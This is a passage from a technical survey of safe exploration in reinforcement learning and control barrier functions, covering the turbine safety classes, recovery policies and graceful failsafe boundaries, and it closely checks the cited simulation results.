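The test against $\tau$ also uses only part of the classification. It is meant to reject fatal and supercritical actions, and it admits critical ones as long as the backup policy can prevent damage afterwards. At each step, the method therefore works as a binary filter, similar to Bastani's predictive shield but with a learned estimate in place of the simulation.

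### The gas-turbine benchmark

Hans and colleagues tested the method on BurnSim, a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. Its operator wants as much power as possible, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. The state consists of the fuel setting $f$, between 0 and 1, and the humming $h$. At each step the controller lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05. The humming then becomes

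$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\; \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right),$$

and the reward is

$$r_t = 4 f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2.$$

A transition is fatal if its reward is below $\tau = -1$. Above a fuel setting of 0.5, the humming grows at every step, because the factor $2f$ is greater than 1. The controller needs six cuts to get from 0.8 to 0.5, and the humming keeps growing during the first five. The table shows two turbines that start at 0.8 and cut fuel at every step, one with an initial humming of 3 and the other with 1.9.

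| Fuel | Humming, from 3 | Reward | Humming, from 1.9 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.90 | 2.44 |
| 0.75 | 4.50 | 1.49 | 2.85 | 1.96 |
| 0.70 | 6.30 | 0.44 | 3.99 | 1.37 |
| 0.65 | 8.19 | −0.91 | 5.19 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 9.83 | −2.33 (fatal) | 6.22 | −0.05 |
| 0.55 | | | 6.85 | −0.61 |
| 0.50 | | | 6.85 | −0.82 |
| 0.45 | | | 6.16 | −0.66 |

The first turbine starts in a supercritical state, so no sequence of actions can save it. If the fuel stays above 0.6, the humming grows without limit. If the fuel comes down to 0.6 by any route, the humming will by then be at least 9.83, and at that fuel level the turbine can't be saved once the humming is above about 7.9. The current reward doesn't indicate any of this, since it is 2.24, almost twice the long-run average of the best possible policy.

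The second turbine avoids damage when the controller cuts the fuel, with a lowest reward of −0.82. But if the controller keeps the fuel at 0.8 for one step, the humming rises to 3.04, which is worse than the first turbine's starting level. The state is therefore critical, because one available action leads to a supercritical state and another leads out of danger. An accurate safety function would give −0.82 for cutting the fuel and about −3.71 for keeping it at 0.8, so the controller would reject the second action.

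The same arithmetic classifies every humming value at a fuel setting of 0.8. The state is safe up to about 0.73, critical from there to 1.99, and supercritical above 1.99. Throughout the critical range, raising the fuel would lose the turbine and cutting the fuel would save it. Keeping the fuel unchanged would save the turbine only up to 1.24.

In this benchmark, defining damage by reward makes the same humming acceptable at one fuel setting and fatal at another. A humming of 8 gives a reward of 0.10 at a fuel setting of 0.8 but −1.50 at a setting of 0.5. The extra power at the higher setting earns enough reward to offset the penalty for humming, but it would not make a real combustion chamber any sturdier. Labeling damage separately from reward would avoid this problem.

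Hans and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, the backup policy was a rule that raises the fuel when it is at 0.4 or below and lowers it otherwise. In the second, the program learned a backup policy with the altered Bellman equation from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher. Neither produced a fatal transition, and both covered a large part of the states that are safe to explore. The second covered less, because the learned backup policy was weaker and the safety function rejected actions too early.

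The program then used the recorded data to learn how to run the turbine to maximize reward. The resulting policies earned an average reward of between 1.132 and 1.166 per step, and the analytically computed optimum is 1.166. No policy can average more than 1 without raising the fuel above 0.5, so the optimal policy has to enter the region where humming grows and leave it in time. Exploration that avoided this region could not have found that policy. The benchmark is small, with three actions, two state variables and no randomness. Hans and colleagues left high-dimensional systems and errors in the learned safety function for later work.

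### All four classes follow from one label

The designer of such a scheme specifies only which transitions are fatal, and the dynamics then determine the class of each state. The supercritical states are those that a program removes when it runs the elimination procedure from the previous section with fatal actions forbidden from the start. A remaining state is critical if at least one of its actions is fatal or could lead to a removed state, and safe otherwise.

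A shield therefore already contains this classification. It permits every action in a safe state and removes some in a critical state, while supercritical states lie outside the winning region. When actions are discrete, the options measure $\Lambda$ of Heim and colleagues also contains the classification, since it is zero in supercritical states, equals the full number of actions in safe states, and lies in between in critical ones. Anyone who has computed the maximal safe set for a finite model can add these classes with almost no further computation.

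The program can also work from a log of past runs instead of a model. *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (Davoodi and Komeili, 2021) groups similar states into nodes of a graph and draws an edge wherever the log contains a transition between two nodes. It marks every node that contains a fatal state as risky, then every node whose edges all lead to risky nodes, and so on. For a simulated two-legged walker, about 600,000 recorded steps gave roughly 150,000 nodes, of which about 900 were risky.

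A log contains only what somebody has tried, so Davoodi and Komeili use a weaker definition, in which a state is supercritical if no *known* policy avoids a fatal state. If the graph's nodes are too small, separate runs never share a node, and every state in a run that ended in a fall looks supercritical because the graph contains no path from it that avoids the fall.

Because the classes come from a single label, they carry no information about severity. A turbine that will barely cross the threshold and one that will tear itself apart are both supercritical, and neither the scheme nor $\Lambda$ can rank them.

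### Exploring with warnings and temporary backups

Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (2016), criticized the Siemens method for relying on a safety function known in advance and a fixed backup policy that works everywhere. The criticism of the backup policy is fair, but the one about the safety function is less so, since Hans and colleagues say that a designer can hardly specify that function in advance and has to learn it. However, learning it requires runs of the backup policy, so the method cannot be started on a machine that lacks a trustworthy one.

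The Delft alternative separates damage from reward. A *fatal function* $F$ assigns 1 to every state in which the machine has crashed, run out of fuel, injured someone or otherwise failed, and 0 to all others. A *warning function* $W$ is 1 if there is danger within a known distance of the current state, as a proximity sensor might report. The controller is not given either function in advance and only receives the warnings as it operates. States from which every future path ends in a fatal state are called "lead-to-fatal" and correspond to supercritical states. The warning function does not detect these states. For example, a sensor can report a wall 2 metres ahead, but not that the machine is moving too fast to stop.

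The group's first algorithm, presented in *SHERPA* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2015), deals with this by looking for a temporary backup at every step. A backup is a short series of commands that would bring the machine close to a state it has already visited. The controller refuses any action for which it doesn't find a backup. The algorithm needs only rough bounds on how the machine responds, not a backup policy for the whole state space. In *Reinforcement Learning based Algorithm with Safety Handling and Risk Perception*, Shyamsundar, Mannucci and van Kampen (2016) combined the algorithm with a standard learning method for navigation.

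The 2016 method uses a score instead of searching for a backup. It divides the state space into tiles and gives each tile a value of 1 if the machine has been there, 0 if the sensors have shown it to be safe, −100 if nothing is known about it and −1,000,000 if a warning suggests it may be fatal. The controller predicts which tiles each short command could lead to and picks the command with the highest average value. Mannucci and colleagues also tested a second score, which favours states close to those already visited.

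In a simulated room 10 metres square, a quadrotor received a warning within 2.5 metres of a wall and had to fly for 300 steps without a collision. With random commands, it lasted 19 steps on average. It succeeded in every run using the tile values and in 44% of runs using the closeness score. With the closeness score, if it happened to begin with a turn, it kept turning for the whole flight, which was safe but taught it nothing about the room.

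The second task was to keep an aircraft within 80 feet of its starting altitude without stalling. The controller succeeded in only 15.7% of runs with the tile values and 22% with the closeness score. In a typical failure, the aircraft lost height slowly and the controller did not correct it, because every state it could reach in the next half second was safe. By the time the limit was within half a second's reach, no command could keep the aircraft above it, so the controller chose a command at random and failed.

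The elevator changes altitude only indirectly, through the pitch rate and then the angle of attack, so a correction has to start long before the warning. The quadrotor could turn away from a wall within the few steps its controller looked ahead. A controller must therefore look further ahead when the machine responds more slowly, and a warning zone of fixed width does not adjust for this. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) later paired SHERPA with a variant, OptiSHERPA, which uses safety metrics for systems with more complex dynamics.

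### Separate policies for the task and for recovery

The backup policy stayed in use longer than the four class names. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a safe but mediocre controller and add small random changes to its actions to find better ones. A state counts as known if it is close enough to one in the program's memory. In unknown states, the original controller takes over. This rule, like the Siemens trigger, treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, on the assumption that all damaging states are unknown.

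*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two learned policies. The *task policy* pursues the reward and ignores safety, while the *recovery policy* only reduces risk. A safety critic estimates the probability of a future violation, giving less weight to later violations. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The only safety label is binary, violation or no violation, and the critic learns it partly from recorded violations before the robot starts its task.

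As with a shield that replaces actions, the designer has to decide which action to record the result under. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the action the task policy proposed, rather than the one the robot carried out, so that the policy learns the results of its own proposals. Without this, their program rarely completed its task. In simulation, the full method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method they compared. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it achieved 3 times as many.

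In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was too weak. In the terms of Hans and colleagues, the state was already supercritical in the first case and still critical in the second, a difference that a binary risk threshold does not capture.

The critic in Recovery RL also estimates risk assuming that the current mix of policies stays in control, which makes it pessimistic early in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, compare this to a beginner who drives off a narrow road a few times, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and never learns to use them. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the beginner could keep practising. Their critic therefore estimates whether the *recovery*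 policy could still prevent a violation, which is also what the safety function of Hans and colleagues (2008) assessed.

Zhang and colleagues divide states into failures, dead ends (from which every policy leads to failure) and safe states. In a deterministic setting where every dead end leads to failure within $H$ steps, the risk under the best recovery policy is zero in a safe state and at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ in a dead end, where $\gamma < 1$ is the factor by which the critic discounts each step of delay. A threshold between these two values therefore separates safe states from dead ends exactly. In one simulated navigation task, their method earned an average reward of 14.1 and had 236 violations during training, compared with 1.2 and 408 for Recovery RL. It had fewer violations than Recovery RL in four of the five tasks tested and more in the fifth, which used the most complex robot.

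Later work changed when the recovery policy takes over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) lets the task policy act only in states from which the backup policy will succeed with a stated probability. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) switches to recovery if the predicted risk is high or if the critic has too little data for a reliable estimate. Shithil and Liu trained a real robot arm to insert a USB connector, in three-hour sessions. Unsafe events averaged 56 per session without a recovery policy, 35 with one triggered by a standard risk estimate, and 15 with the combined trigger. They state that their method does not guarantee zero violations, and 15 in three hours is still a lot for equipment that breaks easily.

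A simpler trigger for recovery is leaving a fixed region around a normal posture, such as standing upright. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) hand control to an existing recovery controller whenever a walking robot leaves this region. Some learning methods are valid only if all recent data came from the policy they are improving, so data from the recovery controller biases them. Daneshmand and colleagues count the rewards earned during recovery but adjust the task policy only for its own actions, and they prove that this removes the bias. On three simulated robots, their method caused 21 to 255 times fewer falls during training than the standard algorithm. These results depend on having a good recovery controller, and on one robot 8.7% of interventions still ended in a fall.

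Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, return to a full classification but define it relative to an existing driving policy. A state is *feasible* if that policy will keep the car safe forever from there. It is *recoverable* if the policy would eventually fail but other actions can safely bring the car back to a feasible state. The remaining states are either already unsafe or safe for now but unrecoverable. As with the Siemens classes, one binary label and the dynamics determine all of them. The car follows the original policy in feasible states, and in recoverable states a trained correction returns it to a feasible state as quickly as possible.

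A state can be "unrecoverable" without being "supercritical". In one example, a car on a motorway slip road could have stayed safe indefinitely under a different policy, but it could not get back to the states that the original policy handles. Guan and Li's method treats such a car as unrecoverable, although its safety could still be guaranteed. The advantage is that the correction only has to learn how to return to states the original policy handles, and the rest of the driving is unchanged.

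The original policy collided or left the road in 244 of 1,708 simulated traffic scenarios. The correction repaired 117 of these but caused failures in 13 scenarios that had been safe, which reduced the total to 140. Retraining the whole policy on the same data repaired about 111 but caused 593 new failures. In one scenario that the correction repaired, a car approached a red light while another pulled into its path. The original policy braked and collided. The correction intervened three times, for 2.1 seconds in total, and made the car speed up and pass in front. Full braking, the obvious backup policy for a car, would probably have been the wrong choice there.

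In theory, the correction succeeds from every recoverable state. In these tests, the programs used neural networks to estimate which states were recoverable, and more than half of the original failures remained.

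## One barrier function with a primary and a failsafe boundary

An ordinary control barrier function pushes a system back towards its safe set but does not account for hazards further out, such as a wall. Moon and colleagues propose *graceful* safety control, which uses two values of a single barrier function to define two boundaries. The *primary boundary* is the limit of desirable operation. The *failsafe boundary* lies further out, and crossing it is catastrophic.

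Moon and colleagues argue that systems leave their safe sets often enough to matter. For example, a driver may cut in too close to another car, or a nail may pierce a battery cell and set it on fire. Forward invariance guarantees nothing in these cases because it only covers runs that start inside the set. But worse harm can still be prevented, because the cars have not yet collided and the fire has not yet spread to the rest of the pack. The paper also cites US Airways Flight 1549, which lost engine power in January 2009. The pilot could no longer keep a safe altitude but still landed on the Hudson River.

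### Two boundaries on one scale

The designer starts with a smooth function $H(x)$ that is larger in safer states, and chooses a primary threshold $b$ and a lower failsafe threshold $a$. Moon and colleagues then shift and stretch the scale:

$$h(x) = \frac{H(x) - b}{b - a}.$$

The primary boundary is now at $h = 0$ and the failsafe boundary at $h = -1$. A state is safe if $h \ge 0$, in danger if $-1 < h < 0$, and catastrophic if $h \le -1$. In the wall example from the section on binary safe sets, the object should stay at 3 metres or more and the wall is at 1 metre, so $h = (x-3)/2$. The designer chooses both boundaries, whereas in the Siemens scheme the dynamics determine which states are critical or supercritical. The scaling does not ensure that a machine in the danger zone can still avoid catastrophe.

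The filter accepts an action only if

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma\,\frac{h}{h+1},$$

and a quadratic program picks the permitted action closest to the nominal one, as before. The only change from the ordinary rule $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$ is the denominator. It equals 1 at the primary boundary, so the two rules agree there, and it shrinks to zero at the failsafe boundary. In the wall example, where the controller sets the speed directly and the gain is 3 per second, the constraint becomes

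$$u \ge -6\,\frac{x-3}{x-1}.$$

| Position | $h$ | Lowest permitted speed, ordinary | Lowest permitted speed, graceful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3.5 | −21 m/s | −4.67 m/s |
| 5 m | 1 | −6 m/s | −3 m/s |
| 3.5 m | 0.25 | −1.5 m/s | −1.2 m/s |
| 2 m | −0.5 | +3 m/s | +6 m/s |
| 1.5 m | −0.75 | +4.5 m/s | +18 m/s |
| 1.1 m | −0.95 | +5.7 m/s | +114 m/s |

Negative speeds point towards the wall. At 2 metres, the graceful rule requires the object to retreat at 6 m/s or more, twice the ordinary minimum. At 1.1 metres, it requires at least 114 m/s, twenty times the ordinary minimum. The difference over the whole recovery is smaller because the required speeds fall in the same way under both rules near 3 metres. Starting from 2 metres, the object gets within 5 centimetres of the primary boundary after 0.84 seconds under the graceful rule and 1.00 second under the ordinary one.

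The graceful rule is also at least as strict inside the safe set if the gains are equal, because

$$h - \frac{h}{h+1} = \frac{h^2}{h+1} \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } h > -1.$$

Since $h/(h+1)$ is always below 1, the graceful filter never lets the object approach faster than $\gamma(b-a)$, which is 6 m/s here, even from a kilometre away. The nominal controller in the example commands 5 m/s at 10 metres, and the filter reduces this to 4.67. It intervenes everywhere beyond 9 metres, leaves the nominal controller alone between 9 and 4 metres, and intervenes again below 4. The ordinary filter intervenes only below 3.6 metres. The speed limit falls as the two boundaries get closer together. With the primary boundary 20 centimetres from the wall, it would be 0.6 m/s at any distance. A designer can avoid the problem by using $h$ inside the safe set and $h/(h+1)$ only outside it. The two expressions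 have the same value and slope at zero, and neither guarantee depends on the fraction inside the set.

Moon and colleagues describe their constraint as a zeroing barrier at the primary boundary and the equivalent of a *reciprocal* barrier at the failsafe boundary. A reciprocal barrier function, such as $B = 1/h$, goes to infinity at the edge of the set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* adapts the idea from optimisation, where these functions keep a search away from the edge of the permitted region. The filter limits how fast $B$ can grow, for example by requiring $\dot B \le \gamma h$. Substituting $B = 1/h$ gives $\dot h \ge -\gamma h^3$, so the system can still approach the edge, but more and more slowly.

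The graceful constraint is much stronger than a reciprocal barrier at the failsafe boundary. The reciprocal barrier would require $\dot h \ge -\gamma(h+1)^3$, which would allow the object at 1.1 metres to move slowly closer to the wall, while the graceful constraint forces it away at 114 m/s.

### Proof of both guarantees

Both guarantees follow from one function,

$$V(h) = h - \ln(h+1).$$

$V$ is zero at $h = 0$, positive at every other $h$ above −1, and grows without bound as $h$ approaches −1. Its derivative with respect to $h$ is $h/(h+1)$, the same fraction as in the constraint. Moon and colleagues compare $V$ to the energy stored in a spring that stiffens as it is compressed.

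Suppose the system is in the danger zone. The rate of change of $V$ is

$$\dot V = \frac{h}{h+1}\,\dot h.$$

The fraction is negative there, so multiplying the constraint by it reverses the inequality:

$$\dot V \le -\gamma\left(\frac{h}{h+1}\right)^2 < 0.$$

$V$ therefore falls while the system is in the danger zone. It starts at a finite value and would have to become infinite at $h = -1$, so the system never reaches the failsafe boundary. Since $V$ keeps falling unless $h$ is zero, the system also converges to the primary boundary, or crosses it if the nominal controller moves it further into the safe set.

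A system that starts in the safe set stays there. If it crossed the primary boundary into the danger zone, $V$ would be zero at the crossing and would have to fall from there, which is impossible because $V$ is never negative.

The argument applies only if the constraint holds at every moment, but it does not establish whether the machine can carry out an action that satisfies the constraint.

### What a steady push does

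Without disturbances, the ordinary filter in this example also keeps the object from hitting the wall. An object at 1.1 metres immediately retreats at 5.7 m/s. When the controller sets the speed directly, the failsafe boundary only matters if something pushes the object towards the wall.

Let a steady disturbance reduce $\dot h$ by $d$. Under the ordinary rule, the system comes to rest where $-\gamma h - d = 0$, which gives

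$$h = -\frac{d}{\gamma}.$$

This lies beyond the failsafe boundary whenever $d$ exceeds $\gamma$. Under the graceful rule, the system rests where $-\gamma h/(h+1) = d$, and solving for $h$ gives

$$h = -\frac{d}{\gamma + d}.$$

The denominator is always larger than the numerator, so $h$ stays above −1 however strong the disturbance is. The same value is a lower bound on $h$ when the disturbance varies but never exceeds $d$, because at that value even the strongest disturbance cannot make $h$ fall further.

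In the wall example, one unit of $h$ is 2 metres, so a push of 6 m/s corresponds to $d = 3$. This push carries the object to the wall under the ordinary rule, but only to 2 metres from the wall under the graceful rule. Even a push of 60 m/s would hold the object about 1.18 metres from the wall under the graceful rule.

Earlier work on disturbances gives weaker guarantees. Xu and colleagues also show that the safe set stays invariant if the disturbance shrinks to zero at the boundary. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) similarly shows that barrier functions designed to tolerate errors in the applied action keep the original set invariant when the errors are small, but only an inflated version of it when they are larger. The graceful rule still lets the set inflate, but never as far as the failsafe boundary.

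It does this by commanding more speed. To stay still against a push of 60 m/s, an object must drive away from the wall at 60 m/s, whichever rule its filter uses. The ordinary filter never commands more than 6 m/s before the object reaches the wall, so it fails even if the motor can go much faster. If the motor's top speed is 10 m/s, both filters fail against a push of 11 m/s.

A designer who knew the strongest push in advance could also raise the gain of the ordinary rule. With a gain of 33 per second, the ordinary rule holds the object at the same 1.18 metres against a 60 m/s push. But it would not slow the object until it was about 5 centimetres from the primary boundary, and it would have to update at least 33 times a second. The graceful rule remains gentle near the primary boundary and needs no estimate of the push.

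Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, get much the same result with a single safe set. They add a repelling term to the ordinary rule, which in its simplest form becomes

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h + \frac{\beta}{h}.$$

The system then settles inside the set, at $h = \sqrt{\beta/\alpha}$, and no bounded disturbance can push it out of the set. If the designer puts the edge of this set at the wall, so that $h = x - 1$, and makes $\beta$ four times $\alpha$, the object settles at 3 metres. States between 1 and 3 metres form a buffer zone, from which the system returns to 3 metres once the disturbance stops. This closely resembles having a primary and a failsafe boundary, although the designer declared only one set. The second boundary may therefore be more a convenient way to choose the shape of the rule than a new kind of guarantee.

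The repelling term used by Wang and colleagues, like the one in the graceful rule, is infinite at the edge of the set. To avoid this, they suggest replacing $1/h$ with $1/(h+\sigma)$ for a small positive $\sigma$. But choosing $\sigma$ well requires a bound on the disturbance, and their method was meant to work without one.

### When the controller sets the acceleration

Motors and brakes usually change a machine's acceleration directly and its speed only over time. The rate $\dot h$ then depends on the current speed, which no action can change instantly, so the action first appears in the second derivative $\ddot h$. Such a system has *relative degree* 2.

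The usual solution applies the barrier condition twice. The designer defines $h_2 = \dot h + \gamma_1 h$ and requires $\dot h_2 \ge -\gamma_2 h_2$, which gives

$$\ddot h \ge -(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)\,\dot h - \gamma_1\gamma_2\,h.$$

This is an *exponential* control barrier function. It keeps the system in the set of states where both $h$ and $h_2$ are non-negative, so the safe distance depends on speed. With Moon and colleagues' values of $\gamma_1 = 4.5$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.5$ per second, the guarantee covers an object approaching at 25 m/s only if it is at least 8.6 metres from the origin, although the primary boundary is at 3 metres.

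The graceful version replaces the last term with the fraction:

$$\ddot h + 2\zeta\omega\,\dot h + \omega^2\,\frac{h}{h+1} \ge 0.$$

If the inequality is an equality, this describes a mass on a spring with friction, where $\omega$ sets the stiffness of the spring and the damping ratio $\zeta$ sets the friction. To prove the failsafe guarantee, Moon and colleagues add kinetic energy to the earlier function, but only while $h$ is falling:

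$$E = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\dot h^2 + \omega^2\left(h - \ln(h+1)\right) & \text{if } \dot h < 0, \\ \omega^2\left(h - \ln(h+1)\right) & \text{if } \dot h \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

While $h$ falls, the constraint gives

$$\dot E = \dot h\left(\ddot h + \omega^2\frac{h}{h+1}\right) \le -2\zeta\omega\,\dot h^2 < 0.$$

While $h$ rises in the danger zone, the spring relaxes and $E$ does not increase. $E$ therefore remains finite, and $h$ cannot reach −1, whatever the initial speed. The theorem is about systems that start in the danger zone, but the calculation for falling $h$ does not depend on the sign of $h$, so it also covers an object that enters the danger zone from the safe side at high speed.

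The primary guarantee is more limited and requires $\zeta > 1$, so that the characteristic equation has two distinct real roots and the constraint resembles the exponential one with two positive gains. Inside the safe set, $h$ is at least $h/(h+1)$, so any action that satisfies the graceful constraint also satisfies the exponential constraint with those gains, and the same speed-dependent safe set applies. With $\zeta$ below 1, the system can oscillate across the primary boundary, but the failsafe guarantee still holds.

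### The simulated wall collisions

Moon and colleagues started the object at 25 m/s towards the wall. With the exponential barrier, it stayed clear of the wall when it started 10 or 7 metres away, but hit it when it started 5 or 2 metres away. Solving the equation of motion shows that from 7 metres, the object came within about a metre of the wall and then recovered. From 5 metres it hit the wall at about 5 m/s, and from 2 metres at about 20 m/s.

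They then ran the graceful controller from 5 and 2 metres, with $\omega = 2$ and damping ratios of 2 and 0.5. It avoided the wall in all four runs, and the reported peak accelerations ranged from 200 to 5,500 m/s². Three of those peaks are far too low to be consistent with the controller's constraint.

| Start | Damping ratio | Reported peak (m/s²) | Peak implied by the constraint (m/s²) | Constant braking that would suffice (m/s²) |
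|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 | 200 | 196 | 78 |
| 5 m | 0.5 | 5,500 | at least 33,000 | 78 |
| 2 m | 2 | 3,400 | at least 30,000 | 312 |
| 2 m | 0.5 | 4,500 | at least 350 million | 312 |

The last row serves as an example of how to find these bounds. On the scaled axis, the object starts at $h = -0.5$ with $\dot h = -12.5$ per second, so $E$ is about 79. Friction can remove at most 12.5 before the object reaches the wall, so the spring must absorb at least 66. The spring's energy grows only logarithmically as the distance to the wall shrinks, so the object gets within about 45 nanometres of the wall. The constraint requires an acceleration of at least 350 million m/s² there. The simulation used a time step of one millisecond, which was probably too coarse to record a peak that lasts less than a microsecond. The paper also gives the maximum acceleration as around $10^{-8}$ m/s², presumably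 a misprint for $10^8$, which would fit this calculation much better than 4,500.

The graceful controller avoids the collision by braking too little at first and then extremely hard at the last moment. Constant braking at 312 m/s² from the start would also have stopped the object in time from 2 metres away. That is about 32 times the acceleration of gravity, but only about a millionth of the lowest possible peak in the fourth run.

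The comparison from 5 metres also isn't quite fair to the exponential barrier, because the graceful controller used different gains. With the same $\omega = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, the exponential barrier would have stopped the object at 1.97 metres, and the graceful controller stops it at about 2 metres. The stronger damping, rather than the second boundary, therefore explains why only one run ended in a collision. From 2 metres, the object would hit the wall under the exponential barrier even with the stronger damping, so the second boundary does prevent a collision there, at least if the machine can brake without limit.

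### A car that cuts in and a battery cell on fire

*Graceful Vehicle Collision Avoidance using a Second-Order Nonlinear Barrier Constraint* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2025) applied the idea to traffic. A car is travelling at 30 m/s when another car moves in front of it at 10 m/s. The safe gap is 2 metres plus two seconds of travel, or 62 metres at this speed. With an ordinary barrier function and an initial gap of 10 metres, the car collided, although the filter worked as designed and the barrier function rose towards zero throughout. According to the equation of motion, the collision happens after about 0.8 seconds, with the gap still closing at over 6 m/s.

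The graceful version uses the ratio of the actual gap to the safe gap, with the primary boundary at 1 and the failsafe boundary at 0. Its constraint is the one above with the scale shifted by one. Because the safe gap depends on the car's speed, braking directly affects how fast the ratio changes, so the first-order rule is enough. The car avoided the collision from 10, 30 and 70 metres.

But these simulations had no limit on braking. At a gap of 10 metres, the graceful constraint initially requires a deceleration of about 560 m/s². The ordinary barrier initially requires 23 m/s² and then less, although a constant 20 m/s² would have been just enough to prevent the collision. An ordinary car brakes at perhaps 8 m/s² and would need 25 metres to slow by 20 m/s, so no controller could have prevented a collision from 10 metres.

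A second version of the controller uses the second-order constraint. It limits braking and controls jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to make the ride less abrupt. In the test, the car was travelling at 26.8 m/s when another cut in 15 metres ahead at 17 m/s. The safe gap was about 42 metres. The car braked as hard as it could for about four seconds and recovered a safe gap without colliding. It also recovered safely when the car in front slowed to 10 m/s after the first three seconds.

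This test is more realistic, but it no longer tests the theorem. The braking limit can conflict with the graceful constraint, so Moon and colleagues added a slack variable that lets the program violate that constraint for a penalty. The car is then no longer guaranteed to stay within the failsafe boundary. The test was also mild, since braking at a constant 3.2 m/s² would have kept the car from closing the initial gap while the other car held its speed.

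A battery pack may cross its primary limit and be unable to return. A cell in *thermal runaway*, where heat speeds up the reactions that produce more heat, will not return to a safe temperature, so the useful goal is to stop the fire from spreading to neighbouring cells. The constraint in this section is unsuitable if $h$ is based on the temperature of the hottest cell, because it requires $h$ to rise back towards zero, which cooling may not be able to achieve. *Towards the Graceful Control of Dynamic System Safety* (Moon, 2025) instead uses a non-monotonic barrier function. Its controller prevented thermal runaway from spreading through the pack, while the ordinary barrier controller did not.

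The two applications therefore need different kinds of failsafe. A car that has stopped closing the gap can drop back to a safe distance, so a rule that drives it towards the primary boundary makes sense. The battery's controller has to abandon the primary boundary and protect what is left.

### Brakes with a limit

The main objection to the failsafe guarantee is that it assumes unlimited actuation. Moon and colleagues deliberately leave actuator limits out of the wall example, and their theorems apply to any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the constraint. If the brakes are too weak, no such controller exists, so the theorems guarantee nothing about the machine.

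Engineers who work with barrier functions know this problem. In *Braking within Barriers*, Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) distinguish the *constraint set*, which the user specifies, from a safe set that the system can stay inside with its limited inputs. In *SafeSpace*, Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) note that a constraint set taken from a problem's requirements is generally not controlled invariant. According to *Filtering for Liveness* (2026), controlled invariance is unlikely when the inputs are bounded. In the wall example, the states with $h > -1$ form a constraint set that is not controlled invariant, because they include every position short of the wall at any speed.

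A car is 30 metres from the wall, approaching at 25 m/s, and can brake at 8 m/s². On the scale used in the wall example, $h = (31-3)/2 = 14$, which is far inside the safe set. But the car needs 39 metres to stop, so its state is supercritical. It will pass through the safe set and the danger zone and hit the wall whatever the controller does.

The obvious repair is to measure safety by the stopping margin. For the cart, this is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, $H = p - v^2/(2\bar u)$. The failsafe boundary is then at $H = 0$, where full braking only just stops the cart in time, and the primary boundary is at some reserve, such as $H = 5$ metres. This puts the failsafe boundary in the right place, but the graceful constraint still does not work. If the cart accelerates towards the wall at $a$, which is negative when it brakes, then

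$$\dot H = -v\left(1 + \frac{a}{\bar u}\right).$$

Full braking, $a = -\bar u$, makes $\dot H$ zero, so no action can increase the margin while the cart is still moving towards the wall. In the danger zone, however, the graceful constraint requires the margin to grow, and to grow faster as the cart nears the failsafe boundary. The quadratic program therefore has no solution from the moment the cart enters the danger zone, even though the cart can still stop safely.

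An ordinary barrier condition at the failsafe boundary, $\dot H \ge -\gamma H$, has a solution here, as the earlier cart example showed. The designer can enforce it strictly and treat the primary boundary as a preference. This keeps both boundaries but gives up the single constraint meant to cover both.

For machines without a simple stopping-distance formula, a backup policy can define the outer set. Gacsi and colleagues apply this method to a car braking on a road slippery on one side. Braking each wheel as hard as its grip allows stops the car in the shortest distance but can make it spin, while braking both sides equally prevents the spin but lengthens the stop. Their controller keeps the car's sideways slip and rate of turn within bounds, using braking forces that the road's friction can supply.

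The method starts with a small set around a steady operating point, chosen so that the backup controller never reaches its limits there and provably keeps the system inside. The backup controller then extends this set in the standard way. In simulation, this let the car stop within a short distance without spinning. The method needs an operating point at which the brakes are not already at their limit, so here the driver must turn the steering wheel slowly. It also usually checks the predicted trajectory at only a finite number of moments, which can weaken the guarantee between those moments.

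A set built from one backup policy may be much smaller than the largest possible one. Ong and colleagues combine several controlled invariant sets. A system in any of these sets can stay there, so their union is also controlled invariant. Their filter lets a spacecraft move between overlapping regions, while an ordinary filter would confine it to the region it started in. They tested the method on simulated spacecraft that had to hold a position or an orientation with very weak actuators, and the combined region was significantly larger than the one a standard barrier function provided. A failsafe boundary around such a region would be more restrictive than one drawn at the wall, but the machine could stay inside it.

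## Assigning a permitted response to each safety level

The graceful controller of Moon and colleagues divides states into three classes but applies the same formula in all of them. A designer can instead give each class its own response, such as slowing down in one and stopping in the next. The designer then needs a rule for determining the current level and a table of what the machine may do at each level. The table is easy to write, but it is harder to set the thresholds and to manage the change from one response to another.

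### A four-level monitor for robots that work beside people

*LEANSAFEHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that share a workspace with people. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, so theorems about the monitor apply to the code that runs.

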